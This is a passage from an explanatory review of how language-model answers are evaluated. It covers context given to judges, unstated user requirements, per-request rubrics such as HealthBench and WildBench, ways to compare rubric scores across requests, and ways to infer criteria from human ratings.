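These percentages overstate agreement because the measure doesn't correct for chance. Three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75%, since at least two always match, and five would average 69%. Allowing ties lowers these figures, to 63% and 56% if raters used all three verdicts equally often. So without context, people agreed about as much as they might have by guessing, and with context only a little more. The LLM judges hardly ever declared ties once they had the context, so their 75% to 81% is clearly above chance.

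The gain in human agreement may also come partly from the procedure. Raters who saw the context had to mark whether each answer satisfied each item in it before choosing a winner. Working through a list this way could make raters more consistent, whatever the items were. On queries where one answer satisfied more items than the other, human agreement reached 77% to 83%.

Context also changed which model won. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, with ties making up the rest:

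| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o wins | People: Gemini wins | LLM judges: GPT-4o wins | LLM judges: Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Models and judges | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

LLM judges and human raters agree that GPT-4o loses in the usual setting and wins when everyone has the context. Only the middle row isolates the effect of context on judging, because its answers are the same as in the first row. Giving context to the raters alone changed the LLM judges' favourite in all three pairs (one of them a near tie to begin with), but did not change the human favourite in any of them.

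In the bottom row, the models wrote new answers after being given the context. GPT-4o may have won there because it made better use of the context, which would be a finding about the models more than about the judges. The human percentages also come from fewer than 100 queries per setting, so chance could explain part of the rise from 40% to 53%.

When the models had the context, people called a tie 14% to 20% of the time and LLM judges less than 1%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges check the items one by one and choose based on small differences, while people call a tie when both answers suit the user. Context also made people and LLM judges somewhat less likely to justify a choice by style, length or tone, and more likely to cite relevance or correctness.

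### Whom the default answer suits

Giving context only to the judge can also show what sort of user a model assumes when the query doesn't describe one. Malaviya and colleagues selected queries for which some attribute of the user matters, such as age or cultural background. GPT-4o answered without knowing the attribute, and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated from 1 to 5 how relevant the answer would be to each kind of user. Answers scored higher for users from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. They also scored higher for users with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts.

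The support for this is weak to moderate. People rated answers to 25 queries for each of three attributes, and the Spearman correlation between their ratings and Gemini's was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that a firm conclusion would need stronger correlations. Gemini's ratings were also guesses about what a teenager or a poorer reader would find relevant, so they may partly reflect the model's stereotypes.

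### Later tests with newer models

All these models date from 2024 and are obsolete. Later studies have tested the idea behind the protocol on newer models, but without repeating the protocol. The closest, *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), examines the safety of advice on health and money. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that anyone might ask. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, for instance someone with heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular profile.

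Without a user profile, o3 gave the answers a score of about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those with high vulnerability. The pattern held for all three models in both subjects. Nobody compared o3's scores with those of experts, so the lower scores may be accurate, or they may be too low because the profiles listed so many problems.

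Kempermann and colleagues also added facts about the user to the question so that the model could adapt its advice. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score from a judge without the user's profile. The facts that users said they would mention were nearly the same as those that professionals considered most relevant, so using one list instead of the other made little difference.

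Context does not always change a judge's performance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave LLM judges extra information when they assessed the safety of prompts and answers. The extra information consistently helped on one dataset but had no significant effect on another. Irrelevant information did little harm to most judges' performance.

Sometimes the user supplied the context, but the evaluation left it out. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation when they were generated with and without the earlier messages. An LLM judge found a material difference in 44.7% of cases, after weighting. A benchmark made of isolated final messages can therefore be more underspecified than the conversations it came from.

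### Requirements that emerge during the work

In a long task, the user may not know all the requirements at the start either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, using sessions with coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run a user's software. They sampled 100 real sessions with about 17 user messages each, and annotators compared the first instruction with everything that later proved necessary. The first instruction omitted something important in 56% of the sessions.

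The annotators then looked at the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, and judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of them from what was already available, such as the state of the project, earlier results or error messages. Some of this evidence appeared only as the work went on, so the figure doesn't show how many requirements the agent could have inferred at the outset. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, and hindsight makes a requirement look easier to foresee.

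The paper's main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a plain retry would charge those customers twice. The stated requirement is to retry, but the true requirements include charging each order exactly once. The agent can discover this by reading the logs before it delivers anything, or the owner can add the requirement after customers complain.

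A judge who marks the first delivery against everything the user eventually wanted will penalise the agent for things nobody could have known, while one who marks it only against the first instruction will excuse the double charge. If the tenant had pasted the landlord's letter into his request, a reply with "[amount]" in place of the new rent would be a mistake, because the letter contained the figure. But leaving out the broken boiler would not be a mistake if the tenant decided to mention it only after seeing the draft.

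Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 tasks, each with five requirements that are fixed in advance and that a program can check. An agent can discover all five from the project, but the opening instruction covers at most two, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. When a delivery fails, a simulated user describes the consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent can try again, up to a total of four deliveries.

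Eight recent models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when the instruction listed every requirement, but only 3% to 28% on the first attempt when it did not. When the user reported problems with a delivery, the models fixed 37% to 59% of them by the next one. Of the requirements still unmet after the first delivery, they met at most 18% before anyone mentioned them. An audit attributed 72 of 100 failed attempts to mishandled evidence, such as running a test that showed the fault and then doing nothing about it.

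These results apply most directly to tasks with a right outcome. For example, charging a customer once per order is correct for any shop owner. But how warm a letter should be depends on the user, and the available files don't show this unless they include the user's earlier letters.

### Other ways to supply or test what is missing

Niwa and Iso read 100 examples from a large collection of text-generation tasks and found six common kinds of gap in the instructions: background context, keywords, length, outline, style and theme. For example, "Write a summary about climate change" doesn't specify a length or style, so one might add "Answer with 10 to 20 words" or "Write in a persuasive style". Niwa and Iso produced a dataset of 2,500 examples, about three quarters of which have at least one such addition.

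In this dataset, the reference text stands in for the user's intent. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was given the reference when it wrote most kinds of addition, and Niwa and Iso kept an addition only if it made GPT-4's outputs overlap significantly more with that reference. The additions also raised overlap for other models, by up to 15 ROUGE points, as expected given how they were written and selected. The filter is probably also why only about 2% of examples have a style addition, since a change of tone does not necessarily bring the wording closer to the reference. In a smaller test on 100 examples, overlap rose by 5 points when people picked from additions that GPT-3.5 suggested, but they were also choosing what would best reproduce the reference rather than what they wanted for themselves.

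In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) instead collected 653 real questions from Korean websites, each posted with a picture, and paired every question with a rewrite that states what the user left unsaid. The rewrites raised the scores of six models by 8 to 22 points, with GPT-5 rising from 48.0% to 57.6%. Some of this gain has little to do with intent, because the rewrites also describe what is in the picture. For example, the rewrite of "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" names the video game and the quest, so the model doesn't have to recognise them.

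Evaluators can also leave the request unchanged and give the unstated requirements to the judge. In *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote a checklist for each of 1,329 work requests in 12 languages, including expectations that the request only implies. They refined the lists after seeing how various models answered, because some expectations, like the shop owner's, became apparent only when an answer violated them.

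Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, test agents on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user doesn't mention but would expect the agent to meet. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's wireless earbuds so they can each listen to a podcast with one ear. Besides connecting the earbuds, the agent should notice that the phone plays different sound in each ear and switch to mono. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and another passed, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday performance, and stronger models have appeared since.

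The agents in these scenarios could not ask the user questions, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the requirements reflect their own perspectives. In the earbud task, the agent must also centre the left-right balance, which the user had shifted far to one side. Most people may want that when sharing earbuds, but someone who hears poorly in one ear may have chosen the setting deliberately.

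### The objection that the context is invented

The same doubt applies more strongly to Contextualized Evaluations, because a model wrote the questions and GPT-4o chose the answers, without input from the people who had typed the queries. Evaluators therefore judge which response would suit the kind of user those answers describe, who may have little in common with the person who made the request.

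The invented users may also be too demanding. Someone who asks for help with a pumpkin pie may care only about a gluten allergy. If the context specifies nine preferences, the judge will mark responses down for missing things this person doesn't care about. The contexts may also have contributed to the reversal in GPT-4o's favour. The researchers did not let models judge comparisons that included their own responses, but GPT-4o helped to write the contexts and chose all the answers in them, so the contexts may well specify preferences that it is good at meeting.

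The best defence of inventing context is that judges who are given none have to guess too. Each judge imagines a user, and different judges may imagine different ones. A written context makes the guess visible and holds it constant for both answers, and researchers can change it to see whether the verdict changes. Invented context is therefore useful for testing whether a ranking depends on who is asking, but it reveals little about what the original user wanted. For that, an evaluator needs real evidence, such as the earlier conversation, the user's files or the user's reply to a question.

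### Assume, ask, or judge under several contexts

The tenant's request could come from someone who normally texts the landlord, or from someone who expects a formal dispute and wants a written record. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

| | Four-line draft | Full-page draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant who normally texts | 9 | 5 |
| Tenant who expects a dispute | 3 | 8 |

Let p be the probability that the tenant normally texts. On average the short draft scores 9p + 3(1 − p) and the long one 5p + 8(1 − p), so the short draft is better if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. If p is 0.7, an assistant that writes the short draft without asking can expect a score of 7.2. If it asks first and then writes whichever draft fits, it can expect 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7. Asking is worthwhile unless interrupting the user would take more than 1.5 points off the score.

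If the short draft suited both tenants better, a question could not change the choice and would only waste time. According to *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of medical questions, few evaluations check whether the missing information could still change the conclusion. Most look only at whether a model asks, declines to answer or points out what is missing.

Models can fill in unstated requirements well when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as describing a product or planning a trip. When the prompt left a requirement out, models still met it almost every time in 41% of cases. The figure was 71% for requirements about format but only 23% for those that apply in special circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather. Updates can also change what models do by default.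 A 2024 update to GPT-4o made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because models followed each one less reliably as the list grew.

A default can also depend on something irrelevant to the user. When *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested models on vague financial questions, swapping the columns in the data changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 pairs.

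Models can avoid these errors by asking the user, if the user is there to reply, but they seldom do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise a question as ambiguous when prompted to classify it, yet rarely ask for clarification when answering it. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Evaluation can encourage guessing, since a rubric that describes only a finished answer will reward a guess even when the model should have asked. The grading rule in *AbstentionBench* (2025) instead gives credit for a clarifying question or an answer that covers several readings, and none for a single answer without qualification.

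One long answer that covers every reading of a question is tedious, and the readings may contradict one another. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving separate answers instead, each with the interpretation it assumes. The tenant would get two labelled drafts and could pick one.

An evaluator working from stored requests usually can't ask users for the missing context. The evaluator can still judge the answers under each plausible context and report that the short draft wins for one tenant and the long draft for the other, without estimating p. The same approach works for reward models that take a context as input. But there can be too many contexts to judge them all. Nine follow-up questions with three possible answers each distinguish 3⁹ = 19,683 kinds of user, so an evaluator can only sample them. Kempermann and colleagues chose their sample by vulnerability,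 so it included the people a bad answer would harm most.

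## How can criteria be written separately for each request?

Once an evaluator knows something about what a user wants, it needs criteria that reflect those wants. It can choose criteria from a fixed list, reweight the list or add to it, or write a new rubric for the request. Adapting the criteria more can help them cover more of the request, but it makes scores harder to compare between requests.

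### From a fixed list to a new rubric

The smallest step towards separate criteria for each request is to choose the relevant ones from a fixed list. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines 12 skills, including factuality, completeness, conciseness and readability. For each of 1,740 instructions, GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most, and a judge scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each of those skills. When people checked the skills chosen for 200 of the instructions, they accepted about 95% of the choices.

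On 200 instructions answered by four models, GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.680 with human ratings when it scored selected skills separately, and 0.641 when it gave a single overall score. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the correlation rose more, from 0.360 to 0.424. The judge saw a reference answer in all these tests. Without it, GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.680 to 0.516, so the reference mattered more than the choice of skills.

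ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, keeps its whole list of criteria but lets the request decide how much each one counts. A small network reads the request x and sets the weights, so the score of an answer y is

score(x, y) = Σ wᵢ(x) × rᵢ(x, y)

where rᵢ is the score on criterion i. A coding question might put most of the weight on correctness, for example, and a request for a poem might put it on style. Reweighting can't make up for a criterion that is missing from the list. With SummEval's four criteria, no set of weights puts the tenant's two-sentence reply B ahead of the longer reply A, whether a person or a network chooses them.

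*CAMIEval* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance, factuality and adherence to the instruction as core criteria for every request. A model turns each criterion into a question about the particular request. For "Suggest a snack that you can make in under 5 minutes", adherence becomes "Does the output provide exactly one snack suggestion?" This question may be stricter than the user intended, since someone who asks for a snack might be happy with five ideas.

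When CAMIEval scores a single answer, it also adds new criteria. The evaluator finds them by comparing a good reference answer with a mediocre one and noting what the mediocre one lacks. The mediocre answers come from a model that Fan and colleagues trained on human preference data with the labels reversed, so it learned to write the kind of answer people liked less.

They tested this on 400 summaries written to specific instructions. GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.557 with human ratings when it used the added criteria and 0.481 with the core alone. With SummEval's four criteria the correlation was 0.527, so the tailored criteria were only slightly better than the usual ones on this task, which is still summarisation. The gap between the tailored criteria and SummEval's was wider for a Qwen2.5 judge, at 0.492 against 0.429. Agreement with human ratings was highest with three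 added criteria for GPT-4o and five for Qwen2.5, and fell when there were more.

Other systems write a whole new rubric for each request. Two well-known examples are TICK (2024) and HealthBench (2025). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, classes both as "atomic", meaning that each criterion is a yes-or-no question about one thing. TICK's criteria are constraints taken from the instruction.

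In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) made checklists for 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations with chatbots. They combined questions from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into a list of five to ten for each request, then reviewed the lists by hand. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. The checklist covers each of these requirements and adds a clear and logical structure, which the user didn't mention.

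In WildBench, the judge reads the checklist, describes the strengths and weaknesses of the answer, and then gives a single score from 1 to 10 or chooses the better of two answers. Because the judge doesn't add up the answers to the checklist questions, it can account for a fault that the checklist missed, but nobody can tell how much each item counted. Among the top-ranked models, average scores correlated at 0.95 with ratings on Chatbot Arena. This correlation compares whole models and doesn't separate the effect of the checklists from the effect of using harder requests.

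### Generating and checking a rubric

A system that does add up the answers works in four steps:

1. Read the request, along with any earlier messages or files.
2. Write yes-or-no criteria that a good answer should meet, and give each one a weight.
3. Check the answer against each criterion.
4. Add the weights of the criteria that the answer passes, and divide by the sum of all the weights.

If gᵢ is 1 when the answer passes criterion i and 0 when it fails, the score is

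score = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The tenant's request was "Reply to my landlord in two sentences. Turn down the rent rise, but keep us on good terms." Here is a possible rubric for it, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Where it comes from | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is two sentences long | 2 | Stated | Fail | Pass |
| Clearly refuses the rent rise | 3 | Stated | Pass | Pass |
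| Has a friendly tone | 2 | Stated, as "good terms" | Pass | Pass |
| Contains no threats | 1 | Inferred | Pass | Pass |
| Is ready to send | 1 | Inferred | Fail | Pass |
| Score | 9 | | 6/9 (67%) | 9/9 (100%) |

Reply B now wins because the rubric covers the length limit and the unfilled placeholders, which the four fixed criteria left out. B passes all five criteria, so it scores 100% whatever the weights. Reply A scores 60% if all five criteria count equally, 75% if the weight for length drops from 2 to 1, and 46% if that weight rises to 6.

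Weights can change the ranking when each answer has a different fault. Suppose reply C reads, "We refuse the rent rise. That is final." It fails only on tone and scores 7/9, which beats A. If the weight for tone rises from 2 to 4, A wins with 8/11 to C's 7/11. Whoever sets the weights has to decide whether this tenant would prefer a rude letter he can send now or a polite one he must first shorten and complete.

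The inferred criteria are the riskiest. A tenant who expects a dispute may want to mention legal action, and the criterion "contains no threats" would then penalize the letter he wants. An evaluator might learn this from his earlier letters, but not from the request.

A judge can also make mistakes when checking the criteria. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, took answers that met every criterion in an expert-written rubric and edited them to violate just one. A DeepSeek model flagged only that criterion in 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 34%. The test is strict, since one wrong verdict anywhere in the rubric counts as a failure. These rates rose to 31% and 37% when the judge also saw the broader headings each criterion belonged to.

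### Physician-written criteria

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, relies on people to write the criteria. Each item in a rubric has according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) a criterion, a point value and a record of whether the answer met it. The values run from −10 to 10, and the negative ones penalise harmful or unhelpful content. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule:

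score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

One answer's score can be negative. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations and then raises a negative average to zero.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the rubric for a woman in labour at a small rural health post, who asks what to do if there are complications. Nine criteria add points, up to a total of 75, and five subtract 10 each. An answer might tell her to arrange immediate transport with the staff (10 points), explain that they will organise an urgent transfer if needed (10), list the warning signs (9) and stress that time is critical (9), but also recommend a manoeuvre that a woman in labour can't perform on herself (−10). If it meets no other criteria, it scores 28/75, or 37%.

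The rubric counts some faults twice. An answer that doesn't mention transport misses the 10 points for recommending it and also loses 10 for failing to recommend it. Two other criteria nearly contradict each other, even though experts wrote them. One gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour to progress, and the other deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

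Dhole also tested whether such specific criteria are worth the effort. Several Qwen models had to tell a physician's answer from a bad one using no criteria, five general ones, a set of 37 shared by many conversations, or the physicians' criteria for that conversation. The conversation-specific criteria worked best. With the coarser ones, the models often tied the two answers by passing both. However, a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated conversations, so they were probably easy to catch with specific criteria.

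The main drawback is the amount of human work required. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. Checking answers takes less human work because a model can do it. In five of the seven themes in HealthBench's own validation, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' verdicts at least as well as the average physician did.

### Google's adaptive rubrics

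Google Cloud sells an evaluation service that generates a list of pass-or-fail tests for each prompt, then checks the model's answer against each test and gives a reason for every verdict. In its documentation, Google calls these tests adaptive rubrics and compares them to the small automatic tests that programmers write for their code. It recommends starting with adaptive rubrics rather than fixed ones.

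In the documentation's example, the user wants a four-sentence summary of an article about renewable energy, in an optimistic tone. The service generates three tests to check that the answer summarises the article, has exactly four sentences and stays optimistic. The sample answer ends with a sentence about problems with the electricity grid, so it fails the third test and scores 66.7%. If those problems took up much of the article, a faithful summary might need that sentence, so accuracy and optimism can conflict.

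Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* defines the score as the share of tests passed, so every test counts equally. The standard version calls the model Gemini 2.5 Flash six times for each answer. Customers can also supply their own rubric. For conversations with agents, a newer version first extracts the user's goals from the whole conversation, then writes criteria based on those goals and the agent's instructions and tools.

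Google still uses fixed rubrics to check for safety and for claims that the source doesn't support. This makes sense, because hate speech is a fault regardless of what the user asked for. Neither document reports how often the verdicts match human judgments.

### Better machine-written rubrics

A rubric that a model writes from the request alone can be worse than no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found this with GPT-4o on two sets of answer pairs. The JudgeBench set has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, along with people's votes on them. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

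| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the request and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

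Recursive decomposition, which Shen and colleagues proposed in February 2026, repeatedly splits criteria that are too broad:

1. Collect eight sample answers, and have a model propose criteria based on the request and these answers.
2. Split any criterion that more than two of the samples meet, since it does little to tell them apart. "Has a friendly tone" might become "thanks the landlord" and "says that the tenant would like to stay".
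3. Discard criteria that duplicate others, and those that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's.
4. Repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, then set the weights.

On JudgeBench, this increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. With so many criteria, several may measure nearly the same thing, and the final weights are meant to correct for this. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a weighted vote picks the wrong answer. In simplified form it is

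P(error) ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

where w contains the weights, μ is how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and Σ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and overlap. A larger fraction means a lower limit on errors. For two equally weighted criteria with the same tendency m, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the fraction is

(2m)² / (2 + 2ρ) = 2m² / (1 + ρ)

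If the two criteria's errors are independent, this is 2m², twice the value for a single criterion. If the two always err together, it is m², and the second criterion adds nothing. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that overlap, and it can estimate the overlap from unrated answers.

The JudgeBench gain is probably due in large part to the sample answers, half of which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o, compared with 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. On a mathematics problem, a stronger model's answers may reveal the solution. PPE is a better guide to free-form requests, and there the full method gained 6.6 points over using no criteria. The method's filter also assumes that a stronger model's answer is better, which is less reliable for matters of taste, since a tenant might well prefer the weaker model's shorter letter.

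RubricRAG, from March 2026, has a model write a rubric for each request after giving it rubrics that experts wrote for similar requests. For each new health conversation, Dhole's system searches HealthBench for the 20 most similar ones and puts their physician-written rubrics in Qwen3-14B's prompt. In the test, a judge scored physicians' answers to 300 conversations with both the generated rubrics and the physicians' own. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 with no examples in the prompt, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with similar ones. Training the model on physicians' rubrics gave a correlation of only 0.457.

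Answers scored an average of −0.035 on the rubrics written without examples and 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics. The case of the woman in labour suggests one reason. Without examples, the model wrote five criteria that add a total of 17 points and five that deduct a total of 17. But the criteria that deduct points describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications" (−4 points). If they are applied literally, an answer that does everything right scores (17 − 17)/17 = 0. With similar examples, the model made this mistake in only one criterion, though that criterion deducted 10 points. Over all conversations, the average score on rubrics written with similar examples was 0.408.

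With retrieval, the generated rubrics missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, as measured by similarity in wording or meaning. Retrieval also increased repetition, raising the share of criterion pairs that were too similar from 12.6% to 17.0%. The method needs a library of expert rubrics for similar requests, which few fields outside medicine have.

In October 2026, Qian and colleagues tested which parts of these procedures help. Telling a model to write criteria that separate good answers from bad ones made little difference. Trying out candidate criteria on six sample answers of varying quality worked better, but about 18% of the criteria chosen this way were not valid for the request. Removing invalid criteria before testing the rest worked best, but accuracy in this experiment rose only from 48.1% to 49.9%.

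Their own method, ARTS-Hybrid, combines these findings. It starts from "overall quality" and splits it into narrower criteria, taking the most important branches first. For each split, a model proposes several sets of narrower criteria and rejects those that are unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Two judges then apply the remaining sets to the six sample answers. The method keeps the set that best separates the answers, with the most agreement between the judges and the least overlap. Finally, it checks for missing requirements.

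These are the accuracies on six sets of answer pairs:

| Test set | No rubric | Rubric from the request alone | ARTS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 79.8% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

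ARTS-Hybrid beat judging without a rubric on every set, by about 4 points on average, although the gain on JudgeBench was only four pairs. Simple rubrics lowered accuracy on three sets and raised it on the other three. Shen and colleagues reported a worse result, a drop of 12 to 13 points, so the harm from simple rubrics evidently depends on the models, prompts and test sets.

In both papers, Shen and colleagues' adjustment for overlap made little difference when a model had already chosen the criteria's weights. It gained only about one point over such weights in Shen and colleagues' own tests. When Qian and colleagues applied it to a fixed set of criteria and verdicts, accuracy went from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and from 73.0% to 73.3% with another. Most of the improvement in both papers comes from better criteria.

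### Comparing scores from different rubrics

A percentage score depends on which criteria the rubric includes, so Reply A and the summary in Google's example aren't necessarily equally good just because both scored 67%. If the tenant's rubric also had "is in English" and "mentions the rent", each with a weight of 1, A would score 8/11, or 73%. The gap between A and B would shrink from 33 points to 27, even though neither letter had changed.

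The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If "contains no threats" (+1) becomes "contains a threat" (−1), A scores 5/8, or 63%, under HealthBench's rule. In a more extreme case, Dhole's averages were −0.035 and 0.366 for the same answers and the same judge.

The simplest solution is to compare answers only with others to the same request, so that scores don't have to mean the same thing across requests. Google recommends comparing two models on the same generated tests. Training can work the same way. For instance, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues have a model write eight answers to each prompt and reward it according to how each answer compares with the other seven.

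However, researchers usually want a result over many requests, and averaging the scores brings the problem back. Suppose model 1 scores 100%, 70% and 70% on three requests, and model 2 scores 40%, 75% and 75%. Model 1 has the higher average, 80% against 63%, but model 2 gives the better answer to two of the three requests. The first request decides which average is higher because its rubric spreads the scores so widely. Counting wins avoids this, but treats a narrow win like a large one. Researchers can't use either method to tell whether a model is better at letters than at summaries, or to justify a single pass mark for both kinds of request.

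Another solution is to condense many specific rubrics into a shared list. For Health-SCORE, Yang and colleagues grouped HealthBench criteria with similar meanings and had experts revise the groups, which left 29 general criteria. For example, "Does not invent laboratory results" and "keeps the patient's details accurate" both become a rule against making up clinical information. A model rates how relevant each of the 29 is to a conversation and keeps about 11 or 12. Its choices matched the physicians' criteria 83% of the time.

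Yang and colleagues used the list to train and prompt models, but still graded the results with the physicians' rubrics. On conversations about health data, GPT-5 scored 0.597 when its prompt contained the selected criteria and 0.486 when it contained all 29, so choosing from the list matters. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 when trained with the list and 0.321 when trained with a new model-written rubric for each prompt. This is good evidence that shared criteria can help improve answers, but the study didn't test whether they make scores comparable. Each conversation still gets a different selection, which may be easier or harder to satisfy. General wording also leaves more to the judge, because a shared criterion can only require "the correct differential diagnoses", meaning the right list of possible illnesses, while a physician can name them.

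Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues tackled comparability directly in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), using documents found by a search engine. A judge first compares the documents for one query with each other. This gives a detailed ranking, but a gap of one point can mean more for one query than for another. The judge then asks the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from an easy one about its topic to a hard one about whether it treats the topic in depth. The method assumes that the chance of a pass is

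P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the quality of the document, β is how hard the question is to pass, and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Since β and γ are the same for every query, the answers show how far to shift and stretch each query's scores to put them all on one scale. The amount of stretching varied about threefold between queries. Calibration left the order of documents within each query unchanged, but the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

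*Dual Optimal* (2026) uses a related statistical model to remove the effects of particular judges and rubric items from scores, in a design where every model answers every question. Schmidt and colleagues' approach has not been tested on answers to free-form requests. It would need a few questions that make sense for every request, and some of their existing questions would not. For example, Reply B would fail the question about depth because it kept to two sentences, as the tenant asked.

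## Can criteria be learned from the people whose judgement counts?

Anyone who writes a rubric from the request alone has to guess what people will care about in the answers. The alternative is to start from people's judgements of actual answers. A model can look for criteria that explain existing ratings, or a program can help people put their criteria into words while they grade.

### Inferring criteria from scores

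Xu, Hu and Jiang (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Active Critics in NLG Evaluation*, built an evaluator called Active-Critic that starts from scored examples. Each example consists of an input, a machine-written text and the overall score that people gave it. Active-Critic receives no description of the task and no list of the raters' criteria. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the examples in small batches. For each batch, it describes the task and lists the criteria that seem to matter.
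2. It combines the results into one task description and one list of criteria.
3. It scores each text on every criterion, explains each score, and then gives an overall score.
4. It repeats the scoring with different examples in the prompt and keeps the examples that bring its overall scores closest to people's, as measured by the sum of three correlation coefficients.

The last step changes only the examples in the prompt, so the criteria stay as the model first inferred them.

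Xu and colleagues tested this on SummEval and on collections of dialogue replies, restaurant descriptions and short stories, using up to a quarter of each collection as scored examples. The table gives the correlation with human scores, averaged over the four tasks and the three coefficients.

| Judge model | Plain prompt | Active-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.346 | 0.399 |
| Orca2-13B | 0.418 | 0.468 |
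| GPT-3.5 | 0.372 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.466 | 0.529 |

With Orca2, five scored examples were enough for a reasonable correlation, though more helped, especially with summaries and dialogue.

For SummEval, Active-Critic listed eight criteria. Four are close to the official ones, and the others are clarity, conciseness, coverage and engagement. When Xu and colleagues replaced the inferred criteria with SummEval's own definitions, which the raters had worked from, Orca2's Spearman correlation with the human scores fell from 0.549 to 0.522. The inferred criteria may help partly because their wording suits the judge model, so the higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the raters applied the four extra ones.

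Active-Critic also needs scored examples of the same task, and it produces one list of criteria for the whole task. Someone who makes an unusual request has no such examples.

### Inferring criteria from preferences

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Auto-Rubric in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They use it on mixed requests, and it needs only pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For each pair, a model writes criteria that would explain the choice, and a judge applies them to the same pair. If the judge picks the answer people didn't prefer, the model revises the criteria and tries again.

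The method pools the criteria from ten pairs at a time and keeps a small, varied set. To do this, it represents each criterion as a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then looks for the set R with the highest "coding rate":

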